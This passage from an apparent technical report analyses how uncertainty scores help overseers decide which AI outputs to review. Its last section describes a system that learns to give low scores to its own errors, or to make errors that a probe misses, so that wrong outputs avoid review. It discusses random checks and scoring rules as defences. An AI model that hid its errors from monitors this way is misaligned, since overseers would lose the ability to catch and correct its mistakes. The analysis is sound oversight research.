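where *d̂* is the person's estimate after the advice and *d*\* is the best estimate from the same information. The EVSI here is for someone who already has the person's own information. The actual gain is negative when the second term is larger.

For example, a person estimates a number by averaging ten independent clues, each with an error variance of 100, so the expected squared error is 10. An AI also averages clues, but the person already has three quarters of the AI's clues.

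| AI's clues | Clues the person already has | Error with the best use of the AI | Error if the person counts shared clues twice | Error of the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 25 |
| 8 | 6 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 12.5 |
| 12 | 9 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The weakest AI uses one clue that the person lacks and three that the person already has. A person who counts those three twice would do better without the AI. The stronger versions help, but less than they could.

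In the paper's model, the share of overlapping evidence depends more on the field than on the AI's quality. When the overlap is small, the AI's advice always helps. When the overlap is intermediate, advice from a weak AI does harm, while advice from a stronger one helps. When the overlap is large, people should work alone until the AI is good enough to replace them. These results are theoretical, but the paper cites a study by Agarwal and co-authors in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse.

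An uncertainty score for a text often reflects features that a reviewer will also notice, such as a strange citation, so a reviewer who sees the score may count the same evidence twice. The overseer can reduce this double counting by hiding the score from the reviewer after using it to choose what to review, but reviewers then cannot spend longer on riskier outputs. Another option is to record the reviewer's judgment first and let software combine it with the score. The software needs past cases that include the score, the reviewer's judgment and the truth, and someone must refit it when the reviewers or the AI system change.

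### Calibrated scores that people cannot use well

A calibrated score can mislead people even when they understand it. Suppose a supervisor skims each output, sees a calibrated score, and decides whether to order a full review. At the base costs, the review threshold is 15%.

| Score | Supervisor's impression | Share of outputs | Actual error rate | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Looks fine | 40% | 5% | Accept |
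| 10% | Suspicious | 10% | 30% | Review |
| 20% | Looks fine | 25% | 28% | Review |
| 20% | Suspicious | 25% | 12% | Accept |

This pattern could arise if clumsy wording, which is usually harmless, both raised the score and made the supervisor suspicious. When only the score rises or only the supervisor is suspicious, the cause is more often a real error. The score is still calibrated, and outputs the supervisor finds suspicious are wrong slightly more often overall than the others.

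The best policy reviews a suspicious output at a score of 10% but not at 20%, and its expected loss is 2.05 per output. A supervisor who reviews a suspicious output at 10% would naturally review one at 20% too. If a higher score or more suspicion can never make review less likely, the lowest possible expected loss is 2.2 per output.

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that such cases exist for a broad class of decisions. Calibrating the score separately at each level of the person's confidence makes the natural kind of rule nearly optimal. In the example, the system would output 5%, 30%, 28% and 12%, and the supervisor could apply the 15% threshold directly.

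The software must record the supervisor's impression before it can give such a score, and it needs enough labelled outputs for every combination of score and impression. The experimental support is also indirect. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found better decisions on tasks where the confidence scores met their condition more closely, but the tasks may have differed in other ways.

Their work aimed to explain the earlier finding by Vodrahalli and co-authors that people sometimes decide better with deliberately uncalibrated confidence. A simpler explanation may apply to people who put too little weight on advice. Suppose a supervisor thinks an output has a 4% chance of error, the correct score is 20%, and the supervisor moves only halfway towards any score. The correct score raises the supervisor's estimate to 12%, so the supervisor accepts the output, whereas an exaggerated score of 40%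 raises it to 22%, enough for the supervisor to order the review that the correct score warrants.

The exaggeration works only for people who discount the scores. A colleague who takes the 40% at face value, and for whom a review costs 6, would order a review that is not worth its cost. The supervisor may also notice that the scores are too high and start to discount them further.

### Errors in the measured value

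Even if people used the scores perfectly, the overseer would know their value only from a sample. In the earlier comparison of estimators A and D, the average lead for A was 0.15 per output. On 1,000 test outputs, this difference has a standard error of about 0.1, so D could still be the better estimator. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) about their true values is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j V_j\big] - \max_j \mathbb{E}[V_j]$$

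where *V*ⱼ is the true decision value of estimator *j*. Using no estimator is also an option, with a value of 0. The expectation covers the values that remain plausible after the test. Medical statisticians have used this calculation to decide whether a model that predicts disease risk needs further validation, with a choice between following the model, treating everyone and treating no one.

| Test outputs | Chance that D is better | EVPI per future output | EVPI over a million outputs |
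|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 0.064 | 64,000 |
| 1,000 | 6% | 0.0028 | 2,800 |

Both rows assume that A led by 0.15 in the test, that the error in the measured difference is roughly normal, and that all differences were equally plausible beforehand. After 1,000 outputs, an overseer with a million still to come should spend at most 2,800 on further testing, enough for about 930 labels at 3 each. With only 10,000 to come, the limit is 28, enough for nine labels, so the overseer should choose A even though the 95% interval for the difference still includes zero.

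This EVPI covers only the error from a small sample. If future outputs differ from the test outputs, more labels of the same kind will not reveal the difference.

### Outcomes known only for reviewed outputs

An overseer often learns whether an output was wrong only by reviewing it. With estimator A, records from ordinary work would cover only the 20% of outputs that A flags, and 40% of those are wrong. Someone who treated these records as a random sample would conclude that 40% of all outputs are wrong and that everything needs review.

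Counting every accepted output as correct causes a different problem. Suppose D flags all the errors that A misses, as in the earlier example of the two working together. These errors make up 2% of outputs, and finding them would save another 0.34 per output. But nobody has reviewed those outputs, so the records would show them as false alarms by D. D would appear to add nothing to A, and its own decision value would appear to be 0.45 instead of 0.85.

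The overseer can correct for this by having reviewers check a random sample of accepted outputs and giving each one more weight. If they check one in twenty, each checked output counts as twenty. A leaves 800 of 1,000 outputs unflagged, so reviewers would check 40 and find one error on average. They would have a 36% chance of finding none, in which case the overseer would estimate that A misses nothing. The overseer therefore has to collect these checks over a long period or have reviewers check a larger share of the outputs.

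Random checks are not always possible. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez mention medical treatments whose benefit a doctor can observe only in patients who receive them. To learn whether a model is right to advise against a treatment, doctors would have to treat patients who are not expected to benefit. Reweighting also fails if reviewers chose past cases by instinct, because nobody knows how likely each case was to be chosen.

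### Disputed costs and probabilities

An evaluator can average over unknown costs, but people may also disagree about how to weight them. Suppose a review costs 3, and estimates of the loss from an accepted error range from 10 to 40. Estimator A is worth between 0.2 and 1.8 per output, and estimator D between 0.35 and 1.35. Both are worth most when the loss is 30. Within this range, A is better when the loss is above 15. People who disagree about the exact loss can therefore still choose an estimator if they agree on whether the loss is above 15.

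The probabilities may also be disputed, and biased ones can make a worthless consultation look valuable, as the tests of boundary regret showed. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, considers decision makers whose evidence supports a set of probabilities and gives no reason to pick one. For example, if two audits of the same AI system found error rates of 4% and 24%, Iskandar's set would contain both rates and every rate between them.

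At the base costs, the EVPI is 0.68 at an error rate of 4% and 2.28 at 24%, but it peaks at 2.55 between those rates. Iskandar shows that the lowest EVPI always occurs at one of the original sources, but that the highest may lie between them, and that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find it. An overseer who cannot decide between the audits can still reject any estimator that costs more than 2.55 per output to run.

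Iskandar's main example compares standard care with a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Three readings of the evidence on the treatment's effect, two sources for the risk of hospital care and two for mortality give twelve sets of probabilities. The usual analysis uses one set and gives an EVPI of £329 per patient. Across all twelve sets and their weighted averages, the EVPI ranges from £84 to £514, although no single set gives more than £349. If the threshold for worthwhile research is £50 per patient, every set meets it, but at £250 the answer depends on which probabilities one accepts.

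The decision value of an estimator is harder to bound, because a score that is worthless under each of two sources can be valuable when they are combined. Suppose a score splits outputs into two equal groups. According to one source, the groups' error rates are 2% and 10%, so the overseer accepts everything. According to another, they are 18% and 40%, so the overseer reviews everything. The score is worth nothing in either case because the overseer treats both groups the same. But an overseer who gave the sources equal weight would use rates of 10% and 25%, review only the second group, and save 0.5 per output.

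An evaluator who checked only the original sources would therefore miss the score's value. Iskandar proves that checking them is enough to find the highest value if the same action is best without the score under every set of probabilities. Even then, the lowest value may come from an average of the sources. In other cases, the evaluator must search the averages for the highest value too, and a coarse search can make the range of values look narrower than it is.

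The range also does not show what information is worth to someone who prepares for the worst. Suppose one action gains 1 in the first of two possible states and loses 1 in the second, another action does the reverse, and nothing is known about which state is more likely. No single probability gives an EVPI above 1. But someone who judges each action by its worst expected result can count on only −1 now and on 1 with perfect information, a gain of 2. Iskandar recommends stating the decision rule beforehand and reporting the value of information under that rule separately from the range.

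### When a request for review is credible

An AI system may itself supply the score or decide when to ask for review. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models an AI that can act or ask, and a person who can trust it or step in. The AI has information about the proposed action that the person lacks, while only the person knows how bad each result would be.

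In Tong's example, a warehouse robot plans to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator cannot see the damage. The retrieval is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, so the expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and the operator would allow the retrieval.

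If the operator treats a request for review as uninformative, asking changes nothing and costs 100, so the robot does not ask, and the load will probably fall. But if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, a request is a credible signal that raises the operator's probability of a hazard from 30% to 100%, and the operator stops the retrieval.

Too many requests can eliminate this benefit. For an operator with these payoffs, a robot that asks only when there is a hazard gains an average of 222 per retrieval. If it also asks in a fifth of the safe cases, and the operator always stops it, the gain falls to 148. The gain disappears when the robot asks in about 60% of the safe cases.

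The overseer can make requests credible by stating when the system will ask and checking that it does. An operator may also learn from experience to respond to them, but only after some harmful retrievals. Tong analyses a robot that asks before the operator has learned to respond, accepting the initial loss so that later requests will work. This is worthwhile only if the operator is likely enough to care about the damage.

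### Scores from a system with something to gain

The robot and the operator in Tong's game share the same payoff, so the robot has no reason to mislead. A system trained to get its outputs through without correction may have one. If lower scores help wrong outputs avoid review, training could favour low scores for those outputs without anyone intending it.

Suppose estimator A relies on the system's own reports, and the system starts giving low scores to some errors that A used to flag. The overseer still reviews every flagged output.

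| | Original scores | Half the flagged errors hidden | All the flagged errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged, per hundred | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Error rate among flagged outputs | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, per hundred | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Saving per output | 1.0 | 0.32 | −0.36 |

The original test was accurate, but it measured the scores before they affected what the system gained. An overseer who saw only the reviewed outputs would find fewer errors and might conclude that the system had improved.

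Random checks of unflagged outputs can reveal the change, because the system cannot avoid them by lowering its scores. If reviewers check one in twenty, they would find an average of one error per 1,000 outputs before the change and three when half the flagged errors are hidden. A batch of 1,000 is too small to tell these rates apart reliably. Over 10,000 outputs, the difference between about 10 errors and 30 would be clear, but by then the overseer would have accepted about 400 extra errors.

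A developer could also reward accurate scores with a proper scoring rule. If an output has a 40% chance of error, reporting 15% instead raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.25², or 0.0625. To offset the benefit of avoiding a review, each unit of Brier penalty must lower the system's reward by at least 16 times that benefit.

Missing outcomes can undo this incentive. If reviewers check all the flagged outputs but only one in twenty of the others, a system that hides an error usually avoids the penalty. The developer can restore the correct average penalty by multiplying the penalty on each randomly checked output by twenty. But training would depend on rare, large penalties and may be slow or unstable.

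A system does not directly control a score that comes from a separate estimator, such as a probe of the system's internal activations. But if developers then train the system to get low scores from the probe, the system may learn to make errors that the probe misses. The overseer would have to measure the probe's value again after each round of training, on outputs chosen without using the probe.
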